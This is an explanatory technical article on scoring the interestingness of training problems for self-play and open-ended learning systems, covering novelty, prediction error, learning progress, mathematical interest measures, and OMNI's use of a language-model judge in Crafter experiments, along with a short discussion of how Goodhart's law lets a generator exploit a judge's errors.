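# Using language models to judge which training problems are interesting, and how those judges get exploited

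## Why a learning system must choose its own problems

Most machine-learning systems train on problems that people have collected. Some newer methods have the system write its own problems, or pick them from a pool far too large to work through, so it needs a way to judge which ones are worth training on. One proposal is to use a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text, much of it by people writing about what they find fascinating or dull. The language model scores the problems, and the scores influence what another model trains on. Whether this works depends on how accurate the scores are, and on whether they stay accurate once training optimizes for them.

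### Reinforcement learning

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error. In the standard setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment by following a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. After each action, the environment returns a new observation, and a reward function scores how good the action was in that situation. The goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward. The agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that earned reward more likely, without anyone showing it the right action.

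A language model that solves problems acts by writing an answer, and its reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this setup needs no worked solutions to imitate, only questions whose answers a program can check. But someone still has to supply the questions, and good ones are scarce and slow to write. The paper also raises a more speculative worry that if a system ever surpassed the people teaching it, it might have little left to learn from their problems.

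The difficulty of training problems matters as much as their number. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of a problem so hard that the solver (the model in training) never succeeds at it. The solver then never earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. A problem that the solver always gets right is no better, since there is nothing left to improve. Useful problems are somewhere between these extremes, and which problems those are changes as the solver learns.

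### Open-ended learning

Open-ended learning is training with no final task, in which the system keeps finding new problems to learn from. This is a working definition, as the field has not agreed on a stricter one. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on what separates open-ended learning from related ideas such as lifelong learning. They proposed basing the definition on a single property: the process never stops producing things that an observer considers new.

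*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if, however much of it the observer has studied, some later output will always be harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the past makes later output easier to predict. In the paper's test case, a television showing random static is not open-ended because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, the surprises continue, but the output is not learnable because the old channels give no clue to the next one.

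Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum information an agent needs about its environment to reach each level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. Most textbook bandits, which are simple settings where each action gives a noisy reward, do not meet this definition. Even with infinitely many actions whose rewards are unrelated, the useful information grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps, so an endless supply of things to try is not enough for open-ended learning.

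A rich environment gives a learning system an endless supply of possible tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which proposed using language models to judge which tasks are interesting, observes that most tasks picked at random are impossible or currently too hard. Discarding those still leaves countless easy variations. Its example is an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent can learn each one, but it never moves on to anything else.

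There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 810,000 ordered pairs to multiply, and one procedure handles them all. With four-digit numbers there are 81 million pairs, but hardly anything new to learn. A person could in principle write a syllabus that skips the repetition, but they would have to know the relative difficulty of every task and revise the order as the learner improved. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical in large task spaces, so an automatic procedure has to choose the tasks instead.

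### The loop

That procedure is usually a loop. In *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding problems with autotelic generative models*, Oudeyer draws one for a curious child. A measure of interestingness picks the next goal, the child attempts it, and the errors update the child's model of the world. A record of where that model is uncertain or improving feeds back into the measure. Systems built on language models have much the same structure. A single multiplication problem, with invented numbers, can illustrate the whole loop.

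1. A generator writes a candidate problem, usually from a seed. For Zhao and colleagues the seed is a handful of the system's own earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different. Suppose the generator sees 17 × 6 and 8 × 24, and writes 17 × 24.
2. A program checks that the problem makes sense and computes the answer, 408.
3. A formula, a judge or both score the problem. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use needs the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Here the solver tries eight times and reaches 408 twice, a solve rate of 0.25. The formula pays nothing for a solve rate of 0 or 1 and otherwise pays 1 minus the solve rate, so the problem earns 0.75. A judge reads the problem itself. Suppose it gives 0.2 out of 1, because the solver has already practised dozens of two-digit products. Bailey and colleagues multiply a similar solve-rate term by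 the judge's score, which in this case would leave 0.15.
4. The solver trains. Its two correct attempts earn reward, and the steps that led to them become more likely.
5. The results inform the next proposals. The problem joins the store from which later seeds come. Some rounds later the solver gets 17 × 24 right seven times in eight, the formula pays only 0.125, and the generator earns more by moving on, perhaps to three-digit numbers.

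In some systems, the score determines which problems the solver trains on. In others, it is the generator's reward, so training makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of problems that scored well. A judge can score a problem earlier than a solve-rate formula can, because it needs only the problem's text, not attempts to solve it.

Some papers call the generator a proposer, conjecturer or challenger, and some call the judge a guide. One model can fill more than one role. *Evolve on Graph* (2026), for example, uses the same parameters to write questions under one prompt and answer them under another. Researchers call it self-play when a model learns from problems, answers or verdicts that it or a copy of it produces.

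Scores become outdated as the solver improves, so the loop has to keep measuring. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) runs the solver on each new batch of problems and uses those of middling difficulty to estimate the current limit of the solver's ability. The generator's reward depends on that estimate, so making problems bigger or harder does not by itself increase the reward.

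Loops of this type depend on accurate scores, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) names a reliable reward signal as a central obstacle. In arithmetic, code and formal proof, a program can provide that signal by checking answers. But *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that verifying an answer does not show how much the solver would gain from training on the problem. A calculator can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, but it can't determine whether a hundredth two-digit product is worth training on. A measure of interestingness has to do that.

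### Three meanings of "interesting"

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a problem can have any of them without the others.

A problem is useful to a solver if training on it makes the solver better. This depends on the solver and on when it trains on the problem. The usual stand-ins for usefulness are the solve rate and learning progress, which is the recent change in the solver's success rate on a problem.

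A problem may appeal to people as worthwhile and new. Zhang and colleagues look for problems of this kind. They concede that "worthwhile" and "new" are hard to define, but they hope a language model has learned what people mean by them from human writing. The judgment also depends on who is judging. Hughes and colleagues imagine three observers of a series of aircraft designs. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. An aerospace engineering student would find them novel and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand every design and perhaps find none of them new.

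A problem may also help the solver towards a harder problem chosen in advance. Bailey and colleagues start with a list of theorems that their solver cannot yet prove, and their generator writes a simpler related theorem for each. *CompassPlay* has a similar aim, but compares the direction in which a problem would push the solver's parameters with the direction that would improve the solver's performance on a set of reference problems.

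An interesting problem is not always one that a solver can learn from, or one that helps it reach a target. The multiplication from the loop, 17 × 24, is a good exercise for a solver with a solve rate of 0.25 on it, but hardly anyone would call it interesting. Fermat's last theorem fascinated mathematicians for centuries, but a solver still struggling with two-digit products would learn nothing from attempting it. If the target is 347 × 268, the problem 347 × 8 is dull but useful, because its answer is one of the three partial products that the long multiplication adds up. A puzzle about prime numbers with the same solve rate would please a human reader more but bring the solver no closer to the target. A formula based only on the solve rate would give both problems the same score.

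What a judge is asked to assess matters, because human writing is decent evidence of what people find appealing but contains nothing about what a particular half-trained solver can currently do. A judge can take account of the solver's ability only if its prompt includes the solver's record. The core hypothesis of Bailey and colleagues' method is that a language model can recognise a useful step towards a harder problem. Their judge gives each problem a single score for both its relevance to the target and how cleanly it is stated, though cleanness is closer to human taste.

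### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that once people or machines start optimising a measure, it stops being a good measure of what they wanted. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when people try to use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general mechanism, in which optimisation amplifies slight differences between the stated goal and the real one. The law is an adage, not a theorem, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how its force depends on the statistics of the gap between measure and goal. The paper gives an example of over-optimisation in which very large gaps are more common than a bell curve would predict.

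The law matters here because every score in the loop stands in for something nobody can measure directly, and the loop exists to raise the score. Suppose a judge slightly overrates problems with elaborate stories. This does little harm if the judge is used once, to sort problems that people wrote. But if its score is the generator's reward, elaborate stories are rewarded in every round, and the generator can raise its score by putting the same two-digit product into one new story after another. Exploiting the judge means raising the score through the judge's errors without improving the quality it should measure. The term doesn't imply that the generator intends to do this. Simply keeping the highest-scoring candidates also favours the judge's errors, even if the generator is never trained.

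Formulas have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for novelty that produces many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. They turned to language models partly to avoid such failures, but in 2023 they predicted that any model of interestingness would show pathologies once it became a target, and that tuning a generator to score well with the judge might make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting. This prediction is worth taking seriously partly because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, strong optimisation can push a system into regions where the measure no longer tracks the goal, even if weaker optimisation gave no sign of trouble. A judge that does well on ordinary problems may therefore still fail on the ones a generator learns to write for it.

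## Measuring interestingness by formula

Researchers tried to measure interestingness with formulas long before language models could be used to judge it. These formulas use quantities that a program can compute, such as the distance between a new result and earlier ones, the error of a prediction, or the share of attempts that succeed. Most are designed to measure usefulness to the learner, though those written for mathematics are designed to measure something closer to human taste.

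### Novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed a search that rewards only behaviour unlike any it has found before. The paper argues that rewarding measured progress towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end, a problem it calls deception. For example, escaping a Chinese finger trap requires pushing your fingers further in first, so a search that rewards pulling them outwards never succeeds. A reward for novelty can't mislead a search in this way, because it ignores the goal. Lehman and Stanley also expected novelty search to produce increasingly complex behaviour, because there are only so many simple ways to behave, and once the search has used them up, anything new has to be more complicated.

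The usual measure, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* describes it, is the average distance from a behaviour x to its k nearest neighbours, n₁ to nₖ, among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours:

novelty(x) = (d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, nₖ)) / k

Suppose a robot's behaviour is the spot where it stops in a maze, and k is 3. If the three nearest earlier stopping points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot's novelty is their average distance, 2. If another robot's are 6, 7 and 8 metres away, its novelty is 7, so the search builds on that robot instead. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. It also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those from the goal-based search.

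The formula depends on the distance d, and whoever chooses d has to decide which differences matter. That choice is easy for stopping points in a maze but not for arithmetic problems. If d compares answers, 17 × 24 and 12 × 34 count as the same problem, since both give 408. If d compares wording, the same product inside a new story counts as far from every earlier problem.

### Prediction error and compression progress

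Another approach compares an observation with what the agent expected. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the error:

reward = distance between the predicted and the actual observation

A large prediction error suggests that there is something left to learn. As the model improves, the error and the reward fall, and the agent moves on. But some errors never fall. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the standard example, the "noisy TV", which is a screen that switches to a random image whenever the agent takes a particular action. The next image is unpredictable, so the error stays high and the agent gets the most reward by repeating that action.

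*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a TV into a maze. The TV drastically slowed learning, although agents that trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a simpler world in which the unavoidable prediction error is easy to calculate. Half of a 30 × 30 grid shows 200 new random bits at every visit. The best possible guess is 0.5 for each bit, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains. A reward equal to the error would stay at about 7 for each visit to that half, while the reward for the predictable half would shrink.

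*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one repair, which was to predict only the features of the world that the agent can affect. This fails when the agent gets a remote control for the TV, because the noise then depends on its actions. The noise doesn't have to be truly random either, as the *Large-Scale Study* points out, since a weak model or a partly hidden environment has the same effect. For a solver, the equivalent would be a word problem with a missing number, which it would keep getting wrong without learning anything.

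An older repair rewards errors that shrink over time. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, puts the idea in terms of data compression. Any regularity in a body of data allows an observer to store it in fewer bits. Schmidhuber calls data subjectively beautiful to the extent that the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting to the extent that this is changing:

interestingness(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

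Here D is the data and B(D, t) is its beauty to this observer at time t. In practice the agent stores everything it has observed, keeps improving its compressor, and earns a reward equal to the number of bits each improvement saves.

An observer who knows nothing about multiplication has to store every answer in a log of 1,000 two-digit multiplication problems, which takes up to 14 bits per answer, or up to 14,000 bits in all. Once the observer learns the rule, it can compute the answers from the questions, so it saves those bits minus the length of the rule. The next 1,000 problems are boring because the observer already has the rule and saves nothing more by learning from them. A log of random answers is boring from the start because no rule can shorten it. Schmidhuber makes the same point with an agent that sits in the dark and one that sits in front of white noise. Neither makes progress,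 because the agent in the dark can already predict its data completely and the agent facing the noise never will.

This handles the noisy TV problem, but there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a given body of data. Progress therefore depends on the agent's compressor, and a pattern the compressor cannot find scores the same as noise. The agent can also measure the saving only after it has learned, so it has to predict the saving from experience when deciding what to study next.

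### Solve rate and regret

When a learner works on separate tasks that it either solves or fails, success rates can measure interestingness instead of bits. The simplest rule picks tasks of medium difficulty, with a solve rate between two thresholds. Zhao and colleagues' formula, 1 minus the solve rate except at solve rates of 0 and 1, is a smoother version of this rule.

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) explain why a middling solve rate can be misleading. Their agents played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. An agent can get jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If one in five starts is in a jungle, even a perfect agent can't exceed a solve rate of 0.2, and Zhao and colleagues' formula would give the task a score of 0.8 forever. Thresholds that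 suit one task or stage of training may also not suit another.

Text problems do not have random starting positions, but luck still affects their solve rates. A solver that guesses among four options has a solve rate near 0.25 on a question it doesn't understand.

Regret compares an agent's average performance on a task with the best performance known:

regret = maximum known return − average return

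A large gap between the maximum and average reward is supposed to mean there is a lot left to learn. Kanitscheider and colleagues object that when chance is involved, the maximum may come from a lucky attempt that no amount of skill would repeat. Regret also fails on the jungle planks example, giving it a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This matches the score from Zhao and colleagues' solve-rate formula because the two formulas are identical when the only rewards are 0 and 1 and the maximum comes from the same batch of attempts as the average: both give 1 minus the solve rate if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 if none does.

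### Learning progress

Kanitscheider and colleagues score a task by the recent change in its solve rate instead of by the solve rate itself. Once the agent has mastered jungle planks, the solve rate for them stops changing, so the score falls to zero however high that rate is.

Subtracting an old solve rate from a new one is the obvious way to measure change, but the result depends heavily on how far apart the two measurements are. If they are close together, the difference is mostly luck. If they are far apart, it misses what has happened recently. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the expected squared error of such an estimate, for small gaps, as

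error² ≈ 2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

where Δt is the gap in time, n the number of attempts in each measurement, σ² the variance of a single attempt and μ″ the curvature of the success curve. The first term shrinks as the gap grows and the second term increases, so the best gap is somewhere in between.

Their method avoids choosing two particular moments by keeping two running averages of each task's success.

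1. The fast average moves part of the way towards each newly measured solve rate: fast = old fast + a × (solve rate − old fast), where a is a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. The slow average follows the fast one in the same way: slow = old slow + a × (fast − old slow).
3. Learning progress is the absolute difference, |fast − slow|.

The slow average lags behind while success is rising, which opens a gap that closes once success levels off. Because the formula takes the gap's absolute value, a falling solve rate also counts, which sends the agent back to tasks it is forgetting.

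Suppose a solver has mastered two-digit multiplication, and two further tasks are available. Task A is three-digit multiplication, such as 347 × 268. Task B is two-digit multiplication again, but with a full stop after every digit of the answer, so that 17 × 24 gives 4.0.8. and not 408. At first the solver fails task B by writing ordinary answers, and then it picks up the format. Let a be 0.5, start all averages at zero, and suppose that both tasks have the same invented record:

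| Round | Solve rate, A and B | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both tasks get the same score in every round because the formula's only input is the record of successes. The record doesn't show that A is a new skill and B is a formatting habit. Task B could easily score higher. If the solver learns the full stops quickly, with solve rates of 0.4 and 0.8 in the first two rounds, B's learning progress after round 2 is 0.20, twice A's.

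B's score falls once the solver has mastered this format, but a new format can bring the distraction back. The answers could have commas or dashes between the digits, or be spelled out in capital letters. The solve rate on each variant starts low and rises. *OMNI*, by Zhang and colleagues, points out this weakness. It keeps learning progress as one filter and adds a language model as a second.

The last column of the table shows a refinement. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted their agent to learn many tasks, not to perfect a few, so they pass both averages through a function before subtracting:

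f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

This enlarges differences between low solve rates and shrinks differences between high ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes one from 0.50 to 0.69, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes one from 0.93 to 0.95. It also corrects for delay. In the table, the plain score peaks in round 4, when the solver has nearly finished learning, while the reweighted score peaks in round 1. The curriculum then devotes most of the training to the tasks with the highest scores.

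Kanitscheider and colleagues tested this on 107 Minecraft items that the agent had to fetch or make on request, and counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. When the requested items were picked at random, the agent learned 17. Adding a bonus for collecting any item, whatever the request, raised this to 43. Limiting the bonus to items that the agent could not yet reliably obtain raised it to about 70, and adding the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82.

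So the bonus accounts for most of the gain. The study has no run with the curriculum alone, and each figure comes from a single run because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. However, the researchers say they found little variation between runs. They published the study as "partial work", without the comparisons to other methods that they would normally include.

A version that counted only improvements reached 79 items but was unstable. When the agent got better at fetching saplings, the curriculum kept it on the surface, where it improved at other surface items too. Meanwhile it forgot how to mine, but the score didn't count the drop in its success underground. It took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps before the agent began to improve at underground items again.

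### Rules of interest in mathematics

A program that explores mathematics can generate endless definitions and conjectures, nearly all of them dull. Early programs relied on hand-written rules, and *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these programs. AM, from 1977, used 243 heuristics to look for concepts and conjectures in elementary set theory and number theory. Graffiti used several heuristics to conjecture relations between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). HR, from 2000, used a small set of rules to build new concepts from old ones and scored the results with simple measures.

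Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of HR's measures as formulas:

- Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, four are prime, so "prime" would score 0.4.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct the concept.
- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs.
- Productivity is the share of the theory that builds directly on the concept.
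- Novelty depends on how many concepts in the theory have exactly the same examples. The formula as printed goes up when more concepts share them, which looks like the reverse of novelty, so the measure's poor results may say little about the idea behind it.

The study proposes having a language model write the measure. In its test environment, FERMAT, an exploring program starts with a few concepts, such as zero, the successor function and equality. At each step it can apply one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. One rule, for example, turns "y is x times z" into "there is some z for which y is x times z", which means that x divides y. A short scoring program rates each concept, and those ratings guide what the exploring program builds on next.

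FERMAT evaluates the scoring program by the theory it leads to, counting how many items the explorer reaches from a fixed list. The list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook for number theory, and 67 for arithmetic in a finite field of 27 elements. "Interesting" here therefore means roughly what mathematicians have thought worth teaching.

EvoAbstract improves the scoring programs by evolution. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones. Each new program guides 16 explorations, and its fitness is the number of list items found. Every eight rounds, the model also extracts reusable pieces from successful programs and stores them in a library that later programs can call. Without the library, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier technique for evolving programs with a language model. Both methods ran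 four times, for 64 rounds each time. The table gives the average number of list items found per 60-second exploration.

| Source of the measure | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
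| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The larger model, GPT-4o, did little better than chance when it wrote scoring programs without feedback. Its programs tended to reward concepts with many connections and long constructions, which drew the explorer towards irrelevant early concepts. A hand-written formula, 1 divided by the number of construction steps, beat its average program in all three settings. Repeated testing contributed more to performance than any sense of mathematical interest GPT-4o had picked up from its training.

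The library, EvoAbstract's distinctive feature, did not clearly help. Plain FunSearch did better in two of the three settings. In the third, EvoAbstract led by 1.57 items, a small margin compared with the standard deviation of 10.50 across its four runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the stored pieces sped up early progress but then confined the search to familiar patterns.

Starting from zero and the successor function, the best explorers reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from arithmetic, they reached powers and prime numbers. Even so, 24 of 180 items is about 13% of the list. Some measures also rated equality far too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. Evolution selected programs by the same count that the table reports, so the results show how well a search can fit a list of known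 mathematics, but not whether the winning programs would rate a good idea highly if it weren't on the list.

### Rewarding a generator for what its output teaches

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) at Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere train two small models from random starting parameters. One model, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language, and each program prints a sequence of bytes. The other, the solver, learns to predict every next byte. The researchers use no list of human ideas in their reward.

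At first they considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. They rejected this because a program can make any sequence harder by mixing in random bytes, which is the noisy TV again. Their reward instead asks whether a sequence would push the solver further in the direction in which it has been learning:

reward = |⟨g, P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

g is the gradient, which is how much the solver's error on this sequence changes with a small change in each parameter. θ_now is the solver's current parameters, and θ_past is its parameters from halfway through training so far. P rescales each parameter's movement using the training algorithm's step sizes, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

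Suppose there are two parameters, no rescaling, and θ_past − θ_now is (2, 0), so all recent learning has gone into the first parameter. A sequence with gradient (1, 0) scores 2. A sequence with gradient (0, 3) scores 0 despite its larger gradient, because it affects only the second parameter, which recent learning has not changed. A sequence that the solver has already mastered has a gradient near (0, 0), so it also scores about 0. Cowsik and colleagues expect random bytes to score low, like the second sequence, because their gradients have no consistent direction and do not add up to lasting change.

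The researchers tested whether the solver got better at predicting real data that neither model had trained on, including text, images, music and speech. The loss on real data never enters the reward, so this is an outside check, though not a fully independent one, because the researchers used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. With more computation, the solver's predictions improved steadily, and much faster than those of a solver trained on programs drawn at random from the same language. A third solver, trained on sequences from random grammars, did better on text and code but substantially worse on images, music, audio and speech.

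By round 512 the generator had also written programs that print geometric, Fibonacci-like, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs. Whether such sequences cause the improvement on real data is an open question.

Cowsik and colleagues also varied the reward in models with one million parameters and measured the loss in bits per byte, where a blind guess scores 8. On text, the loss was 7.75 with random programs and 5.34 with the full method. Reversing the sign of the reward raised the loss to 10.62, so the reward does separate better programs from worse ones.

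But the loss on text still fell to 5.96 when the rewards were shuffled among the programs in each batch, which destroys any link between a program and its score. Shuffling kept about three quarters of the improvement on text and a little over a third on images. The paper rightly takes these results as evidence that the reward matters, but much of the gain on text must come from other parts of the procedure, possibly from reusing old programs and making small changes to earlier ones.

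The variant closest to plain learning progress, which rewards the actual drop in the solver's error on a sequence, only reached a loss of 7.40 on text. Comparing the solver with itself one step earlier, instead of halfway back through training, gave a loss of 6.39. Some runs of both variants failed badly, which inflates these losses, but the pattern fits Kanitscheider and colleagues' analysis of measurements taken too close together. All the models in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the researchers chose their formula after trying several others at small scale.

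### What the formulas leave out

A formula based on success or error doesn't account for what a problem is about, and it relies on past performance. Zhang and colleagues observe that people often sense that something will be useful long before they can say for what, as when children pick up skills in play or scientists explore a field with no application in mind. Learning progress rewards such an activity only while the learner is getting better at it. Cowsik and colleagues' reward favours whatever extends recent learning, so a sequence that would open an entirely new direction scores low until the solver has begun to move in that direction.

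These formulas are also hard to apply to new problems. Learning progress is measured from a history of attempts at the same task, which a newly generated problem doesn't have. Even a solve rate takes several attempts to estimate, so scoring 1,000 candidates at eight attempts each takes 8,000 attempts before any are selected.

When there are too many tasks to measure learning progress on each, Kanitscheider and colleagues suggest training a network to predict it. They also suggest a method that sorts tasks into groups and averages progress over each group, so that the curriculum would no longer depend on explicit task labels. In principle, grouping could also deal with the trivial variant. If 4.0.8. goes into the same group as ordinary two-digit products, which the solver mastered long ago, its apparent progress nearly disappears in the average. If it gets its own group, its progress counts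 as much as progress on three-digit multiplication. The formula takes the groups as given, so a person or a model has to read the two tasks and recognise that the full stops don't matter.

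## Asking a language model which problems are interesting

In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues have a language model do this reading and filter out the boring tasks.

### The argument from human writing

People can often recognise an interesting task even when they can't define what makes it interesting. Zhang and colleagues compare this ability to Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". A model trained to predict what people write should learn some of that judgment.

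A judge might also identify tasks that an agent could learn but has never completed. Suppose an agent can handle delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its learning progress on egg peeling is zero, the same as for an impossible task. A language model given a list of the agent's skills could predict that the agent only needs more attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a future use, but in their main experiments with fixed lists of tasks, the learning progress formula still determines which tasks are learnable.

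Even if a language model has absorbed people's tastes, those tastes may not suit the system being trained. People write for readers who already know a language and everyday facts, such as what a kitchen is for. An agent that starts without this knowledge might learn a lot from a task those readers would find dull.

### How OMNI uses the verdicts

The prompt has three parts:

1. An instruction, which tells the model that the goal is to learn as many different skills as possible.
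2. A description of the environment, including its objects and how it words its tasks.
3. Two lists, one of tasks the agent already does well and one of tasks to judge.

The model answers True (interesting) or False (boring) for each task on the second list. The prompt for Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, also includes three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the sample answers are False for "collect wood", "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood", and True for tasks such as "make stone sword".

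OMNI does not ask about the whole list just once. It sorts the tasks step by step:

1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting group.
2. It asks the language model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can do everything in that group, and sets those aside.
3. It repeats both steps until it has sorted every task.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, that task enters the interesting group first. The model then marks collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood as boring, and the next task to enter might be placing a table. Each task enters the interesting group based on the agent's success record, and the model, which doesn't rank tasks, only removes those that resemble it too closely.

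The verdicts then change how often the agent practises each task. Learning progress gives task i a weight wᵢ, and the verdict gives it a multiplier mᵢ, which is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one:

chance of training on task i = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ)

Suppose there are ten tasks, "make stone pickaxe" and nine variants of "collect wood", and each has a weight of 0.1 based on its learning progress. Without the judge, the agent spends 10% of its training on the pickaxe and 90% on wood. If the judge marks the nine variants as boring, the weight of each falls to 0.0001. The total is now 0.1009, so the pickaxe gets 0.1 / 0.1009, or about 99% of the training, and the nine variants share the remaining 1%.

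The judge's two kinds of mistake have different effects. If it wrongly accepts a dull task, the task keeps its weight from learning progress. If it wrongly rejects the pickaxe and accepts one of the wood variants, the pickaxe's share drops from 10% to about 0.1%. OMNI sorts the tasks again each time it evaluates the agent, so a later sort may correct the mistake. But the researchers saved the model's answers and reused them across runs, so an identical question would return the same wrong answer.

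### The Crafter test

Zhang and colleagues took 15 Crafter tasks that they considered interesting and mixed them with 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. The impossible tasks were placeholders that the agent always failed. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci. Each method had 10 runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 0.2. The table gives the median across runs.

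| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Learning progress and judge | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

Random choice does badly because 91% of the tasks are impossible. Learning progress alone filters those out, so the judge accounts only for the rise from 55 tasks to 82. The agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 against 46, even though it rarely trained on them, probably because they use the same skills as the interesting ones. For example, an agent that reliably finds and collects wood can also do it five times.

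To see how much the judge's errors mattered, the researchers replaced the judge with an oracle, a hand-written rule that gave the 15 chosen tasks a multiplier of 1 and all the others 0.001. Across Crafter and BabyAI, a second environment, only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference between the judge and the oracle.

Despite this near-tie, the main Crafter result is only weak evidence that GPT-3 has learned what people find interesting. The oracle uses the researchers' own definition of boring, not a survey of what people think. The worked examples in the Crafter prompt also label repeats of a mastered task as boring, so GPT-3 mostly had to extend a pattern in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler program did just as well on this test. It used an embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions get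 similar numbers, and it rejected tasks that fell into the same cluster as one already accepted. The Crafter result is still good evidence that removing repeats helps.

Two harder versions, with 30 million steps per run, show more clearly what the language model adds. The first included 105 compound tasks, each combining two of the original 15, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe. The oracle treated all of these as boring. The agent learned 67 tasks with learning progress alone, 96 with the judge and 101 with the oracle, and some of the differences between the judge and the oracle were significant. The embedding program did significantly worse than the judge. It tended to overrate "collect wood and stone" because the description is longer and less like the others, while "collect coal" looks much like "collect wood". It takes some reasoning about skills to recognise that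 a compound task adds little for an agent that can already do both halves.

The second version added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The agent knew no English and received each task as a set of arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn what "gather" and "collect" meant separately. The oracle therefore counted synonyms of the 15 original tasks as interesting, but GPT-3 marked them as boring. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3's judgments, only slightly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, and 389 with the oracle's. GPT-3's judgments did help more on the tasks the oracle considered interesting, where the agent scored 66, against 53 with learning progress alone.

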